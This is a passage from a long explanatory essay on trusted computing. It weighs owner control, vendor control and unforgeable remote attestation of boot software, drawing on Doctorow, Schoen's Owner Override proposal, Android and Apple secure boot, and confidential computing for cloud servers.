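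His second argument is about property. Under the doctrine of first sale, a buyer can do as they like with what they have bought, even if this costs the seller money. Doctorow admitted that he liked this argument partly because it wins debates in the United States, especially in Silicon Valley. The argument also gives an employer absolute control over the laptops it issues, because it owns them, and he came back to this later in the talk.

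The human-rights argument is that a government that controlled the boot-verification keys could use people's devices to spy on them or censor what they hear. In Doctorow's hypothetical examples, Iran allows imports only of computers capable of undetectable surveillance, and the British government requires publicly funded cochlear implants, which restore hearing, to block or report "extremist" speech. These examples don't establish how likely a government is to try this.

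Doctorow also considered machines that can kill bystanders. He thought determined attackers would get around a lock that let self-driving cars run only government-certified firmware. A safe car also has to cope with other cars that behave badly, whatever software they run. He was less sure about aircraft and nuclear plants, which regulators already inspect so closely that control over their firmware might not spread to ordinary computers.

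### Owner-set keys in practice

An owner who replaces the platform key on a PC can already be nearly certain what software it runs. A few Android models, including Google's Pixel phones, now offer similar assurance. Android Verified Boot checks the operating system against a key before starting it, and these phones accept an additional key from the owner.

To install a key, the owner first unlocks the bootloader. This step erases the phone's data and needs confirmation on the phone itself, so neither a thief nor malware can use it to reach the owner's files. The owner then installs an operating system along with the public key that matches its signature, and locks the bootloader again. From then on, the phone runs only systems signed with the maker's key or the owner's key. At each start, it displays a warning and a short fingerprint of the owner's key, which the owner can compare with the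 expected one.

People install GrapheneOS, a version of Android with extra privacy and security features, in this way. Most do not sign anything themselves. The GrapheneOS developers hold the private key, and the phone's owner has chosen to trust them, much as Doctorow imagined an owner choosing to trust Ubuntu or EFF.

Heads, an open-source firmware project, does something similar for laptops. Purism and Nitrokey have sold laptops with versions of it. The owner keeps a private key on a USB token and also acts as the verifier. A typical start goes like this:

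1. The firmware measures itself and sends the measurements to the TPM.
2. The TPM holds a secret that the owner sealed to the correct measurements when setting up the laptop. It releases the secret only if the new measurements match.
3. The firmware combines the secret with the current time to produce a six-digit code and displays it. The owner's phone has a copy of the secret and displays the same code.
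4. If the codes match, the owner continues, and the firmware checks the signatures on the kernel and other boot files against the owner's public key.

If someone has altered the firmware while the laptop was in a hotel room, the measurements change, the TPM does not release the secret, and the code does not appear. This kind of attestation needs no endorsement certificate or outside verifier, because the owner set up the secret in person. However, the owner has to sign the new boot files with the token after each kernel update and seal the secret again after each firmware update. The method also still depends on an accurate first measurement.

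The chip makers still sign the lowest layers of firmware on both devices. Some apps may not run on the phone, even though its verified boot works as well as before.

### The dispute over Palladium

The second half of the owner-control view, about what a machine reports to others, comes from an argument that began in 2002. Microsoft, Compaq, IBM, Intel and Hewlett-Packard had founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) in October 1999, according to Purdue University's *Trusted Computing*. Few people outside the industry paid attention until July 2002, when *Newsweek* reported on Palladium, a Microsoft plan to redesign the PC around security hardware. Microsoft later renamed Palladium the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base, and the Trusted Computing Group replaced TCPA.

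Critics called the plans a scheme to enforce DRM. In October 2002, IBM's David Safford replied in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* that the critics had lumped together TCPA, Palladium and DRM, presented speculation as fact and misunderstood the technology.

Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* describes EFF's meeting that autumn with TCPA members and Intel staff, who asked how they could redesign the technology so that it mainly helped people trust their own computers. Seth Schoen, EFF's staff technologist, was already working on an answer. His first sketch would have let the owner read any data on the machine, including data that a program had sealed. A year later he applied the idea to attestation.

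Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk*, defended much of the new hardware, including isolating programs from each other in memory, protecting the path from the keyboard to a program, and sealing keys so that a virus could not steal them. He rejected rumours that the new PCs would refuse to run unapproved programs or would spy on their users. His main objection was to remote attestation, because it works just as well against the owner's deliberate changes as against changes made by a virus.

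Schoen used online banking to explain this. Some banks at the time "required" Microsoft's Internet Explorer, but customers with other browsers set them to identify themselves as Internet Explorer. The banks couldn't tell the difference, so the requirement had little effect. If a bank could demand an attestation, these customers would have to use the browser it chose or lose access to their accounts. Microsoft's own MSN site had briefly turned away other companies' browsers, and users got around this the same way.

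Schoen's file-server example concerned competition between software makers. Samba is a free program that lets a Linux machine act as a Windows file server and lets other systems use Windows servers. Its developers worked out Microsoft's protocol by studying how it behaved, without needing Microsoft's help. If Windows machines required an attestation before sharing files, Samba could fail even if it followed the protocol perfectly, because the attestation would show that it was not Microsoft's program. Schoen concluded that a computer's owner usually benefits when other people can't be sure what the computer is running.

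### Owner Override

Schoen proposed to give that uncertainty back to the owner without giving it to attackers. With Owner Override, an owner physically at the machine can order the TPM to sign register values the owner chooses. In the earlier toy example, the expected system left 5 in the register and an altered bootloader left 15. An owner who had installed that bootloader on purpose could have the TPM sign a 5. If a virus had installed it, the owner would not use the override, and the report would contain the true 15. A report would then mean that nobody had changed the software without the owner's consent.

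The design has to prevent a virus from using the override itself. TCPA and Palladium already had a suitable feature for other sensitive operations, called a physical presence indication. The hardware accepts certain commands only after someone at the machine does something physical that software cannot imitate, such as pressing a button.

The technology blog Freedom to Tinker welcomed Schoen's first sketch but pointed out that people other than the owner often have physical access to a machine, so they could also press a button to trigger the override. The 2003 version therefore also required the owner's credentials. An employee using a company laptop could not use the override without the company's credentials, so the company could still use attestation to check what its staff were running.

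Schoen set out the gains and losses in a table, which looks like this with its points arranged side by side:

| | Ordinary PC | With attestation | With attestation and Owner Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote party can detect changes made without the owner's knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| An organisation can enforce its rules on its own computers | With difficulty | More effectively | More effectively |
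| A game server can stop players from cheating with altered software | No | Yes | No |
| A project can trust calculations done on strangers' computers | No | Yes | No |
| A vendor can protect users from their own mistakes | With difficulty | Yes | With difficulty |
| A third party can enforce DRM, lock-in or forced upgrades against the owner | With difficulty | Yes | With difficulty |

In the third and fourth rows, Schoen gave up something other people value. He conceded that Owner Override would disappoint developers who wanted to trust a remote computer while distrusting its owner. He thought this was acceptable because ordinary PCs had never offered that ability, so the override would take away nothing PCs could already do.

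### Whether attestation is voluntary

TPM supporters answered that nobody has to send an attestation, since the owner can decline a request or turn the chip off. Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), a blog post that praised much of Schoen's paper, developed this reply by arguing that customers who dislike a service's terms can do without the service. Schoen had assumed that the same services would exist without attestation, but some companies might offer films or data only if they could protect them. Attestation would then give customers more services to choose from. If customers hated the terms, a competitor could win them over with better ones.

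Schoen's paper had already argued that the right to refuse means little when refusing has serious consequences. A customer whose bank, employer and file server all require a report will send one. A year later, responding to the Trusted Computing Group's draft principles in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, Schoen (2004) added that an on/off switch gives very limited control. Car enthusiasts do not fully control a car that they can drive anywhere but cannot modify.

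EFF made a similar point by comparing attestation to voting. A secret ballot protects voters from threats and bribes because they cannot prove how they voted. Computer owners who cannot prove which software they run have the same protection, and attestation removes it even for owners who would prefer to keep their choice private.

Each side is right about a different kind of service. Attestation gives customers an extra option when a film studio would never have sold downloads without it, but it removes an option when a bank that already serves every browser begins to demand reports. Schoen's examples were mostly of the second kind. The draft principles suggested that a bank without attestation might not stay solvent for long. He answered that no bank required it at the time and that banks were managing online fraud in other ways.

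In his 2004 comments, Schoen also explains how attestation could exclude less common operating systems without anyone intending it. Before a verifier accepts a new operating system, someone has to check that it is secure, which Schoen thought might cost millions of dollars. Verifiers have good reason to pay for checks on the systems most customers use, but little reason to pay for the rest. Samba's developers could make their software compatible through their own work before attestation, but with it they also need the approval of a verifier that gains little by giving it.

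Schoen's example was Netrek, an open-source multiplayer game. To prevent cheating, its servers accepted only "blessed" copies of the game program. Anyone could read and change the source code, and the developers wanted other people to write compatible programs. But players could not use their altered versions in network games until someone had examined and approved them.

The bank scenario was slow to arrive on PCs. Matthew Garrett (mjg59) gave practical reasons in *A short introduction to TPMs*, written when many computers still came without a TPM. Many existing chips had no endorsement certificate, and there was no trusted public Privacy CA to issue certificates for attestation keys. Doctorow (2022) wrote in *The battle for Ring Zero* that nobody had built the full Palladium and that abuse of the partial versions had been rare, which he credited to technologists who distrust the technology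 and defend users' rights. Garrett's explanation needs fewer assumptions, but it is less reassuring for owners because companies can overcome practical obstacles once they have a reason to.

### What the override would cost

Unlimited Freedom compared Owner Override to fixing the limitations of certificates by letting anyone forge them. If any owner can make a TPM sign false values, a stranger who receives the report learns nothing from it, and it would be simpler to leave attestation out.

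David Wagner, a computer scientist, answered part of this by distinguishing attestation directed by the owner from attestation directed by a third party. A company checking whether an intruder has changed its own servers has no reason to use the override to fool itself. Owner Override keeps this use and removes reports that someone else imposes on the owner. But it was less clear whether a bank and an honest customer, who both want to detect malware, could still rely on attestation.

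Schoen (2003), in *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, replied to Wagner with an attack on his own proposal. It works as follows:

1. An attacker replaces the browser on the customer's PC with one that connects to the attacker's computer instead of the bank.
2. The bank sends a nonce and asks for a report. The attacker passes the nonce on to the customer's PC, whose TPM truthfully signs values that reveal the altered browser.
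3. The attacker throws this report away. Sitting at a second computer, the attacker uses Owner Override to make its TPM sign the normal values with the same nonce.
4. The bank sees a valid signature from a genuine TPM and the expected software. It opens a session, which the attacker can read and alter.

Without Owner Override, the second TPM would have to report the attacker's interception software, and the bank would refuse the connection. Owner Override lets that TPM leave the software out of its report. The TPM maker's certificate is then no longer enough, because it only shows that the report came from some genuine chip. The bank also needs a safe way to learn in advance which chip belongs to which customer.

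This is easy for a company that sets up its own laptops but much harder for a bank whose customers buy their own PCs. The "Yes" in the first row of the table therefore applies only to verifiers who already know the machine. Schoen thought the extra work was worthwhile to get chips that nobody could use against their owners, but he accepted that it might make attestation less useful for some purposes.

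A fraudster could also trick the owner into using the override, for example by phoning, posing as the bank's support staff and explaining the steps. Some vendors raised this problem, and Schoen agreed that probably no design could give owners total control and also protect them from being tricked. A clear warning screen might help, but nobody had yet done the research. He found that vendors mostly had little interest in the override.

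His 2004 comments offered several alternatives. One was to give owners the private attestation keys, or let them create the keys outside the chip and load them in, so that they could sign any report they liked, much as with the override. Another was to remove attestation and keep only sealed storage. A third was for companies that wanted to share confidential documents under contract and needed to rely on each other's machines. Outside organisations would register specific pairs of companies, and only registered pairs could check each other's chips, so a software seller could not demand attestation from the public.

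The last alternative was to make reports slow to check. The TPM would add a secret random number to the register values before signing them, and the verifier would have to try one number after another until the signature matched. A 30-bit number has about 1.07 billion possible values. A verifier that tries a million a second would, on average, find the right one halfway through, after about nine minutes. At that rate, a company would need roughly seven and a half hours to check 50 laptops, while a bank with ten million customers would need about 170 years to check all their computers.

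With 10,000 processors, however, the bank needs only six days. Schoen recognised that verifiers could split the work among many machines in this version, and he suggested a puzzle whose steps must be done in order. Extra processors would not speed up any single check, so a customer trying to log in would still have to wait. But a bank with enough processors could check many customers' reports at the same time, so the scheme deters services that need a quick answer more than services that can afford many processors.

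### Regulating misuse instead

Stefan Bechtold, a legal scholar, doubted that a technical fix was the right approach, and argued in *Owner Override* that the proposal did both too little and too much. It did too little because a company could achieve the same lock-in with sealed storage. The company's program could seal a secret that no rival program could read, and its servers could then talk only to programs that knew the secret. Unlimited Freedom agreed that sealed storage was the main cause of lock-in. Schoen's paper had treated it as something that makes lock-in worse, and the 2003 override did not let the owner open sealed data.

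Bechtold thought the override did too much because it disabled every service that has to account for dishonest users. These services include DRM, which he criticised but did not want to ban from these systems altogether. He added that the override might sometimes be illegal, since US and European law restrict tools for getting around copy protection.

His alternative was to let service providers receive true reports but limit how they could use them. A provider could turn away software for security reasons, but it would have to accept any other software that was just as secure. AOL, for example, could not shut Yahoo's program out of its instant-messaging network just because Yahoo was a competitor. As a precedent, Bechtold cited the settlement of the US antitrust case against Microsoft, which let the company withhold some technical information for security reasons but not simply to block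 competition.

He also noted that the United States seemed unlikely to adopt such a rule soon, and that a company could easily pass off a commercial motive as a security concern. Another problem follows from Schoen's point about the cost of checking minority systems. A rule that protects equally secure software does not settle who pays to prove that it is equally secure. Bechtold did not choose between the two approaches, but he thought lawyers would tend to prefer regulation and technologists the override.

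The Trusted Computing Group tried self-regulation. In design principles published in 2005, it called it inappropriate to coerce people into using a TPM and told companies not to create new obstacles to products working together, except for security. Bruce Schneier, in *Trusted Computing Best Practices*, thought the document was good on the whole but asked whose security it meant. The word could cover protecting a user from malware, a film studio from its customers or a software company from its competitors. The principles were voluntary, so he hoped governments would require their suppliers to comply.

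Bechtold, commenting for Stanford CIS (2005), also praised the document but found no means of enforcing it. The Trusted Computing Group had organised itself as a standards body and held no patents on its specifications, so it could not withhold a licence from a company that broke the rules. Its *TCG Design, Implementation, and Usage Principles (Best Practices)* (2011) page still lists owner control among the aims of the specifications, meaning that the owner decides whether the TPM sends a report. Advocates of owner control also wanted owners to have a say in what the report contains, which TPMs do not allow.

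Doctorow's position hardened. In 2022 he still called remote attestation "cool" as well as incredibly risky, but he ended his 2024 essay by saying that trusted computing modules do not belong in people's devices. One of his reasons was that nobody can safely update such chips, which is too strong a claim for TPMs because their makers can sign new firmware. His later position also offers no other way to get the certainty he praised in 2012, which a TPM gives the owner of a Heads laptop.

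### When the user is not the owner

Schoen's proposal and the first half of Doctorow's talk assume that the person who needs protection owns the machine. Doctorow devoted the rest of the talk to people who depend on computers that belong to someone else, such as employees, schoolchildren, library visitors and people who rent cars. The property argument does not help them.

He began with a business case for giving workers some control. They often know things about their jobs that the IT department does not. When the first spreadsheet programs appeared, employees brought PCs into the office against company rules, and their employers later profited greatly from those machines.

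Doctorow was more concerned about privacy. Many employers install their own certificates on staff laptops and phones, which lets them read encrypted traffic. He gave the example of someone who learns over lunch, through a message on a work laptop, that their spouse has terminal cancer. Most people would be horrified if an employer hid a microphone in the car park to overhear that conversation, but many accept the same intrusion on a laptop because the company owns it.

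It is not always clear who the owner is. The Trusted Computing Group's principles defined the owner as the party whose policy the machine carries out, and the user as the person currently using it. Bechtold noticed that mobile operators had an interest in treating phones as part of their networks. A customer who had bought a phone might then count only as its user, with far fewer rights over the chip. The group responded by dividing the chip's functions among several owners, but it did not explain who would decide how to divide them.

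Doctorow's harder examples involved devices in the body. A company might lease artificial legs to someone who could not afford to buy them, on condition that the legs would walk themselves back if the payments stopped. Banning such controls would protect the customer from the company and from criminals who hijacked the legs, but it might also mean that nobody would lease legs to poor people. He cited an automated car park in Hoboken, New Jersey, to show that disputes over software can already trap people's property. In 2006 a software lock kept every car inside until the garage's owners paid a disputed licence bill.

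He sketched one technical answer, a "user override", using the example of an internet café. A lawyer sits down at one of the café's computers, where the operating system records every keystroke for the police. She presses a key combination that suspends this system and saves its encrypted memory to the disk. A small bootloader then lets her start her own operating system from a USB stick or the network. The bootloader confirms that the café's system is dormant, and she cannot read the café's data. When she finishes, the bootloader deletes her files and restores the café's system unchanged.

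Doctorow admitted that people would find ways around this design. It also conflicts with the idea that owners should choose their own boot keys. The lawyer has to trust the small bootloader, so someone other than the café's owner must control the key that verifies it. Otherwise the owner could replace the bootloader with a tampered copy. Schoen's proposal would also cause the lawyer trouble, because the owner could use Owner Override to make the café's TPM falsely report the genuine bootloader. Customers who rent cloud servers have the same problem, because they may not trust the servers' owner.

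Doctorow's talk uses the example of a customs officer to show how a government could exploit even a well-designed system of owner control. Suppose the first person to switch on a computer chooses the trusted signers and then locks the list with a password. A government could require its customs service to switch on every imported computer first and choose signers who approve only operating systems with surveillance built in. The buyer might later find a way to break the lock, but a police informant could easily notice, because the system is designed to make tampering obvious to owners.

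Doctorow said he did not know how to resolve these conflicts between owners and users. He still wanted people to start working out principles before owners won control of their machines, because he expected the most vulnerable users to suffer if the conflicts were left unresolved.

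## The case for control by the vendor

Under owner control, the owner has to decide which signers to trust, protect a private key from theft, and notice when a bootloader is no longer safe. Supporters of vendor control think most owners would do this badly and that the company that wrote the software would do it better. They also point out that some machines can injure people other than their owners.

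Few defenders of vendor control want the vendor to decide everything. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), written by four Google researchers, describes a system in which an action goes ahead only if the user, the app's developer and the platform all agree. Mayrhofer and colleagues accept that, at first glance, this gives users less power than older operating systems do, and that the platform, seen as a single entity, has too much power over the others because it both takes part in the agreement and enforces it. Their solution is to divide Android into components that limit one another. That helps if one component is faulty, but it does little to restrain the phone's maker, which signs the whole system.

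### Whether owners can judge software and keep keys safe

A boot-verification key protects a machine only if the private half stays secret and its holder signs only good software. Most owners cannot read boot code, so when they approve it they are trusting whoever supplied it. Owners may also store the key badly. If an owner keeps the private key on the same laptop as the kernel it signs, malware that takes over the laptop can alter the kernel and sign it again, and verified boot will accept the result. A vendor can keep its key in special hardware that few of its staff can use.

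Direct evidence about how well owners look after signing keys is hard to find, but there are figures for an easier task, setting a screen lock. Mayrhofer and colleagues cite an unpublished internal analysis of phones from Android 7 onwards, in which 77% of phones with a fingerprint sensor had a secure lock screen, compared with 50% of phones without a sensor. People who don't set a PIN are unlikely to take good care of a signing key. But the gap also suggests that owners do better when the secure option is convenient, although the two groups of phones may have had different kinds of owners.

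Apple lets owners approve software without managing a signing key themselves. On Macs with Apple's own processors, an owner can build a custom kernel and have the Secure Enclave, which manages the key, sign it on the machine. The owner authorises such changes with a password. According to Asahi Linux's *Apple Silicon Platform Security*, written by developers who bring Linux to these Macs, the password normally belongs to the first macOS account set up on the machine. The owner still has to decide whether to trust the kernel.

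Owners' limited skill is therefore a reason to make vendor keys the default. It is a weaker reason to stop the minority of owners who have the skill, or who want to trust another signer, from replacing those keys.

### Tricking the owner

The telephone fraud that threatened Owner Override also works against boot keys. If a caller persuades an owner to turn off Secure Boot or approve a new signer, the caller's software can start before the operating system and hide from any security program that runs later. The fraud fails if the owner has no power to approve the caller's software.

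Mayrhofer and colleagues argue that if an app cannot act with all of a user's privileges, nobody can trick the user into letting it read another app's data. They also warn that people who are asked to approve every action stop reading the questions. Android's accessibility services, for example, help people with disabilities by letting one app read or operate the screens of others. An app needed the user's consent to use these services, but attackers abused them anyway, and Google restricted them.

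This example also shows that a boot lock does little against many scams. Attackers could abuse accessibility services without modifying the bootloader. Android deliberately lets users install apps from any source, and the boot check does not examine those apps.

Verified boot makes it harder for malware to survive a factory reset. The reset wipes the parts of an Android phone that apps can write to and leaves the system software, which verified boot protects. A malicious app disappears with the rest of the data. But if the owner has approved a malicious operating system, the reset leaves it in place.

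### What the malware figures measure

The most striking figures on modified phones come from Zimperium (2025), a company that sells mobile security software. It reported that rooted Android phones faced 3.5 times as many malware attacks as other phones and 250 times as many system compromises. Rooting a phone gives programs access that Android normally denies them, and "jailbreaking" does much the same on an iPhone. Information Security Buzz gives more of the results, which come from Zimperium's own customers:

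| Measure | Modified phones compared with unmodified ones |
|---|---|
| Malware attacks | 3.5 times as frequent |
| Detections of compromised apps | 12 times |
| SELinux disabled | 90 times |
| System compromises | 250 times |
| Filesystem compromises | 3,000 times |

The larger numbers probably count some of the rooting itself as an attack. People who root a phone sometimes deliberately disable SELinux, a part of Android that confines programs, and rooting can also change the filesystem. The malware figure is less affected by this, but people who root phones may also install more software from risky sources. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rooted Devices 250 Times More Vulnerable to Compromise* notes that rooting has declined as manufacturers have added more ways to customise phones, so the people who still do it may be unusual.

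Even taken at face value, the figures make rooted phones a small part of the malware problem. About one in 400 of the Android phones in Zimperium's data was rooted. If a rooted phone suffers 3.5 attacks for every attack on an ordinary phone, then 400 phones suffer a total of 3.5 + 399 = 402.5 attacks, and the rooted phone accounts for 0.9% of them.

Zimperium's comparison of phones with weakened protections to phones with intact ones also doesn't show who should hold the boot key, because an owner can change the key and keep the protections. For example, a Pixel phone that its owner has locked with the GrapheneOS key still refuses altered system software and does not have to be rooted.

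There appears to be no good published study of whether vendor keys reduce infections by bootkits, the malware that infects boot software. A fair study would compare phones locked with the vendor's key to phones locked with an owner-chosen key, using the same model, the same security updates, and similar users and apps. It would need a great many phones if infections are rare, and a way to find malware that can hide from the operating system. Without such a study, the claim that vendor keys reduce bootkit infections rests on reasoning about how the keys work rather than on measured infection rates.

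### Revoking a vulnerable bootloader

A signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the software it covers, so an attacker can reinstall the old version. This is called a rollback attack. PCs rely on the forbidden list to block it, while Apple and Android phone makers use other methods.

Apple explains its method with numbered "security epochs", which increase when older software is no longer acceptable. Suppose the latest epoch a Mac has recorded is 1, the current epoch is 5, and an attacker offers it software from epoch 2. If the software has a general signature that works on any Mac, the machine will accept it, because epoch 2 is later than the one it has recorded. Under Apple's default policy, the Mac needs a fresh approval from Apple's server, as an iPhone does, and the server can refuse anything older than epoch 5. Each approval works on only one Mac, so the attacker cannot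 copy an old version from another.

Android phones can keep their own record of which system versions are too old to start. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow*, a phone with two copies of its system should update this record only after the new version has started successfully. Otherwise, a failed update could leave the phone with a new version that doesn't work and an old one that it refuses to start.

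A single signer makes revocation much easier to organise. If ten million people each sign their own boot software, each has to learn about a flaw and act on it. If 95% do so, half a million machines remain exposed. A vendor can fix the flaw once and send the same update to everyone.

But this is an argument for having a few competent signers, who don't have to be vendors. The GrapheneOS developers, for example, can send an update to everyone who uses their system. The benefit also depends on signers revoking promptly and protecting their own keys, which vendors have not always done. Nobody seems to have compared the number of infections vendor revocation has prevented with the number that owner-chosen signers would have prevented.

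### Machines that can hurt other people

The argument so far has been about protecting the owner from malware or the owner's own mistakes, but some machines also put other people at risk. If the software in a hospital's infusion pump fails, the patient receives the wrong dose. A software failure in an airline's aircraft endangers the passengers. Someone who alters a radio transmitter may drown out other people's signals. Even an expert owner who understands the risk cannot accept it on behalf of the people it affects.

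Android already limits owners for this reason. Mayrhofer and colleagues give the example of changing a phone's mobile-network settings. The user has to choose the change, and the network operator's app has to allow it. The platform can also check whether the change would break the country's rules or might disrupt the network.

Doctorow set out the argument for vendor or government keys in cars before rejecting it. He noted in 2012 that cars were the leading cause of death for Americans aged 5 to 34, and he understood why people would be nervous about home-made firmware for self-driving cars. The obvious remedy is a locked bootloader that accepts only government-certified firmware.

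He doubted that such locks would stop determined attackers, and he also worried that governments could extend the idea to PCs. PCs and games consoles share the internet with hospital scanners and air-traffic control, so a government that requires certified car firmware to keep dangerous cars off the road could argue that every PC needs certified firmware to keep dangerous computers off the internet.

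The best reply is that a lock can deter ordinary owners, even if it doesn't stop attackers. Many people might download firmware that makes a car accelerate faster or brake later, but would give up if they had to defeat a lock to install it. Doctorow is right that self-driving cars should expect bad behaviour from others, but a careful car can't save a pedestrian from a reckless one. A careful car also copes better with one reckless car than with thousands running the same faulty firmware.

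The lock also doesn't have to cover the whole machine. An unlocked Android phone still has locked low-level firmware. Similarly, a car could let its owner change the entertainment and navigation software while keeping the brakes and steering locked. This works only if the two parts are well separated, because locking the brake firmware is not enough if the entertainment system can send commands to the brakes.

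This reply is a good reason to restrict some firmware, but it doesn't show that the manufacturer should decide which firmware to allow. A manufacturer could use the same lock to keep independent repairers out. A regulator could instead test firmware from anyone who submits it and approve whatever passes. There appears to be no good comparison of injury rates for similar cars or medical devices with and without locked firmware, so regulators have to rely on engineering judgement about how much a lock would help.

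### Vendor keys with a way out

Several products use the vendor's keys by default but let the owner opt out. This fits the arguments about owners' skill and convenience, but not the one about public safety, because a reckless owner can opt out as easily as a careful one. The table shows the main options on Macs with Apple's processors and on Android phones that allow unlocking.

| Option | What the owner has to do | What the owner loses |
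|---|---|---|
| Mac, Reduced Security | Hold the power button to start recovery mode, then change the setting | Protection against old, vulnerable versions of macOS |
| Mac, Permissive Security | Use command-line tools in recovery mode | Access to some decryption keys when running a custom kernel, and Apple's support for that kernel |
| Android, unlocked | Run an unlock command and confirm it on the phone | All data on the phone, the signature check on the system, and some apps |
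| Android, locked again with the owner's key | Install the key, then lock the phone | Data added since unlocking, and possibly some apps |

Apple requires someone to hold the power button to change a Mac's security settings because malware cannot do it. A caller could still talk the owner through the steps, but this would take a long time because the least secure setting is not in the ordinary graphical menu. The Eclectic Light Company's *Mastering Secure Boot on Apple silicon* (2024), an independent guide, recommends leaving Macs at Full Security unless there is a good reason to change. It warns that Permissive Security has significant penalties and may take more work to undo.

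Apple's option is more convenient than Android's in one respect. Unlocking an Android phone affects everything on it, whereas each copy of macOS on a Mac has its own security policy, so an owner can keep a fully protected system next to an experimental one. The experimental system loses some decryption keys so that it cannot read the protected system's data.

An unlocked Android phone shows an orange warning at every start. The suggested text advises against storing sensitive data on the phone, which is reasonable when nothing checks the system. If the owner locks the phone with another key, the warning is yellow and mentions only that the phone is loading a different operating system. Either warning disappears after ten seconds.

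These warnings also protect people who buy used phones. The Android Open Source Project's *Device state* explains that a buyer who locks the phone and sees no warning can be confident that it runs the manufacturer's system. It also says that only the end user should be able to install an alternative key, not the factory or anyone who handles the phone in transit. A phone cannot distinguish its buyer from the customs officer in Doctorow's example, but the yellow warning would at least alert the buyer that the officer had installed a key.

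The loss of apps, by contrast, comes from companies that check the phone. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) gives the example of Google Pay, which was disabled on phones that failed SafetyNet, Google's test for modified devices. Wiping the data protects the owner from a thief, and the start-up warning protects a later buyer. Refusing payments may protect the payment company, but it also discourages owners from switching to another system, even a secure one.

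### The Trusted Computing Group's principles

The Trusted Computing Group's 2005 principles offer a standard for judging these products. They cover security, privacy, interoperability, portability of data, controllability and ease of use. Under the security principle, the mechanism for reporting a machine's software should be "fully under the owner's control". Under the controllability principle, participation should be opt-in, and any user should be able to turn the functions off unless that would break the owner's policy.

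According to Schneier, the group first wrote the principles in autumn 2003, but Microsoft delayed their publication until June 2005 by demanding more review. Microsoft also stopped the group from applying them to a specification for software without a TPM. Schneier guessed that Microsoft wanted to exempt Windows Vista, its next operating system, and called for someone to investigate. The Trusted Computing Group later extended the principles to all its specifications, for both hardware and software.

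The principles still don't cover boot-verification keys themselves, because these are not part of the group's own technology. A PC maker could permanently lock the bootloader without violating them. Phones often use other security hardware, so for phones the principles serve only as a standard for comparison.

PCs meet the opt-in rule if the owner can turn the TPM off. O'Reilly's *Descriptions of TPM Capabilities* explains that the early design had two commands for this, one requiring the owner's authorisation and one requiring someone to be physically present. But Schoen (2003) pointed out in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control* that people who opt out can still lose services because other customers have opted in.

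The reporting rule is harder to meet. PC owners can decide whether to send a report, but Android owners have less control because an app can request one without asking them first. If the rule also requires control over what the report contains, as Schoen wanted, neither device meets it.

The 2004 draft of the rule against coercion exempted companies that considered coercion necessary to stay in business. Schoen objected that most companies describe every important decision that way.

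Vendor keys do best on ease of use, since the owner of a new phone gets verified boot without doing anything. In his comments for Stanford CIS, Bechtold praised the group for admitting that ease of use conflicts with detailed control. Under the principles, designers should still avoid reducing the owner's control to a single all-or-nothing choice. A Mac with a separate policy for each operating system comes fairly close to meeting this standard. An Android phone that can be unlocked but doesn't accept the owner's key fails to meet it, because the owner has to choose between the maker's system and no signature check.

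## The case for reports the owner cannot falsify

The arguments for owner control and vendor control are mostly about people who use their own machines, but a hospital might rent a cloud server to analyse patient records. The cloud company owns that server, and its administrators can normally read anything in the memory. The hospital needs evidence that they can't, from a report the company can't change. If the server had Schoen's Owner Override, the company could sign the expected values while running software that copied the records, and the hospital couldn't tell from the report.

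The hospital probably has a contract that forbids copying. But it can enforce the contract only if it discovers a breach, and an administrator can copy a server's memory without leaving any trace that a customer could find. The contract also doesn't stop a dishonest employee, or a hacker who has taken over the company's administration tools.

Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that three parties distrust one another if the hospital uses another company's AI model. The model's owner worries that the cloud company will steal the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The hospital worries that either company will read its records. The cloud company worries that its customers' code will attack its servers.

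Supporters of owner control can accept this use of attestation more easily than most others, because the owner agrees to it. A cloud company gives up the power to read its customers' data so that it can sell them a service. But the same hardware has also been used against people who made no such agreement. Intel put its first version, SGX, into home PCs, where programs that played Ultra HD Blu-ray discs had to use it to keep the films' decryption keys from the PC's owner. Intel later kept SGX in server processors but dropped it from its consumer Core processors, so newer PCs could not officially play the discs. Limiting the feature to servers protects cloud customers without giving film studios the same power over home PCs.

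### Confidential computing

Encryption has long protected files on disks and messages on networks, but a program usually has to decrypt data before working on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Remote attestation proves to the customer that the environment is real. The Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project, includes attestation in its definition of confidential computing, which Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) quote in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.

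On a rented server, the customer's software usually runs in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. A program called the hypervisor divides the server among virtual machines and can normally read the memory of each one. A processor with confidential computing encrypts the protected memory with a key that stays inside the processor, so someone who reads the memory chips directly gets only scrambled data. The processor also checks each attempt to use that memory and stops the hypervisor from overwriting a page or swapping it for another.

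The hospital still needs a way to hand over its records only after it has checked the server. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. The hospital encrypts the records and gives the decryption key to a key broker, a program that runs somewhere the cloud company does not control.
2. The cloud company starts a virtual machine from software that the hospital has chosen. The processor measures the virtual machine's first contents as it loads them.
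3. Software in the virtual machine creates a new key pair and asks the processor for a report. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the broker's nonce and a hash of the new public key.
4. The broker checks the signature, the nonce and the measurement. If they are all correct, it encrypts the decryption key to the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
5. The virtual machine recovers the decryption key with its private key, which exists only in protected memory, and starts work on the records.

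If an administrator has added a program that copies the records, the measurement changes and the broker does not send the decryption key. The report must include the virtual machine's public key. Otherwise, the administrator could forward a genuine report with their own public key and receive the decryption key in the virtual machine's place.

The cloud company can still switch the server off, a threat that Nertney and Mandakolathur say the design does not address. Attestation also does not catch flaws in the hospital's own program, such as a bug that sends records to the wrong address.

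### Protecting one program or a whole virtual machine

Intel introduced SGX (Software Guard Extensions) in 2015. It protects an enclave, which is one part of a single program. The operating system starts the program and gives it memory but cannot read the enclave, so the customer does not have to trust the operating system. But developers have to split the program into protected and unprotected parts, or adapt it with a special library. SGX is therefore better suited to a small program that guards keys than to a large AI system.

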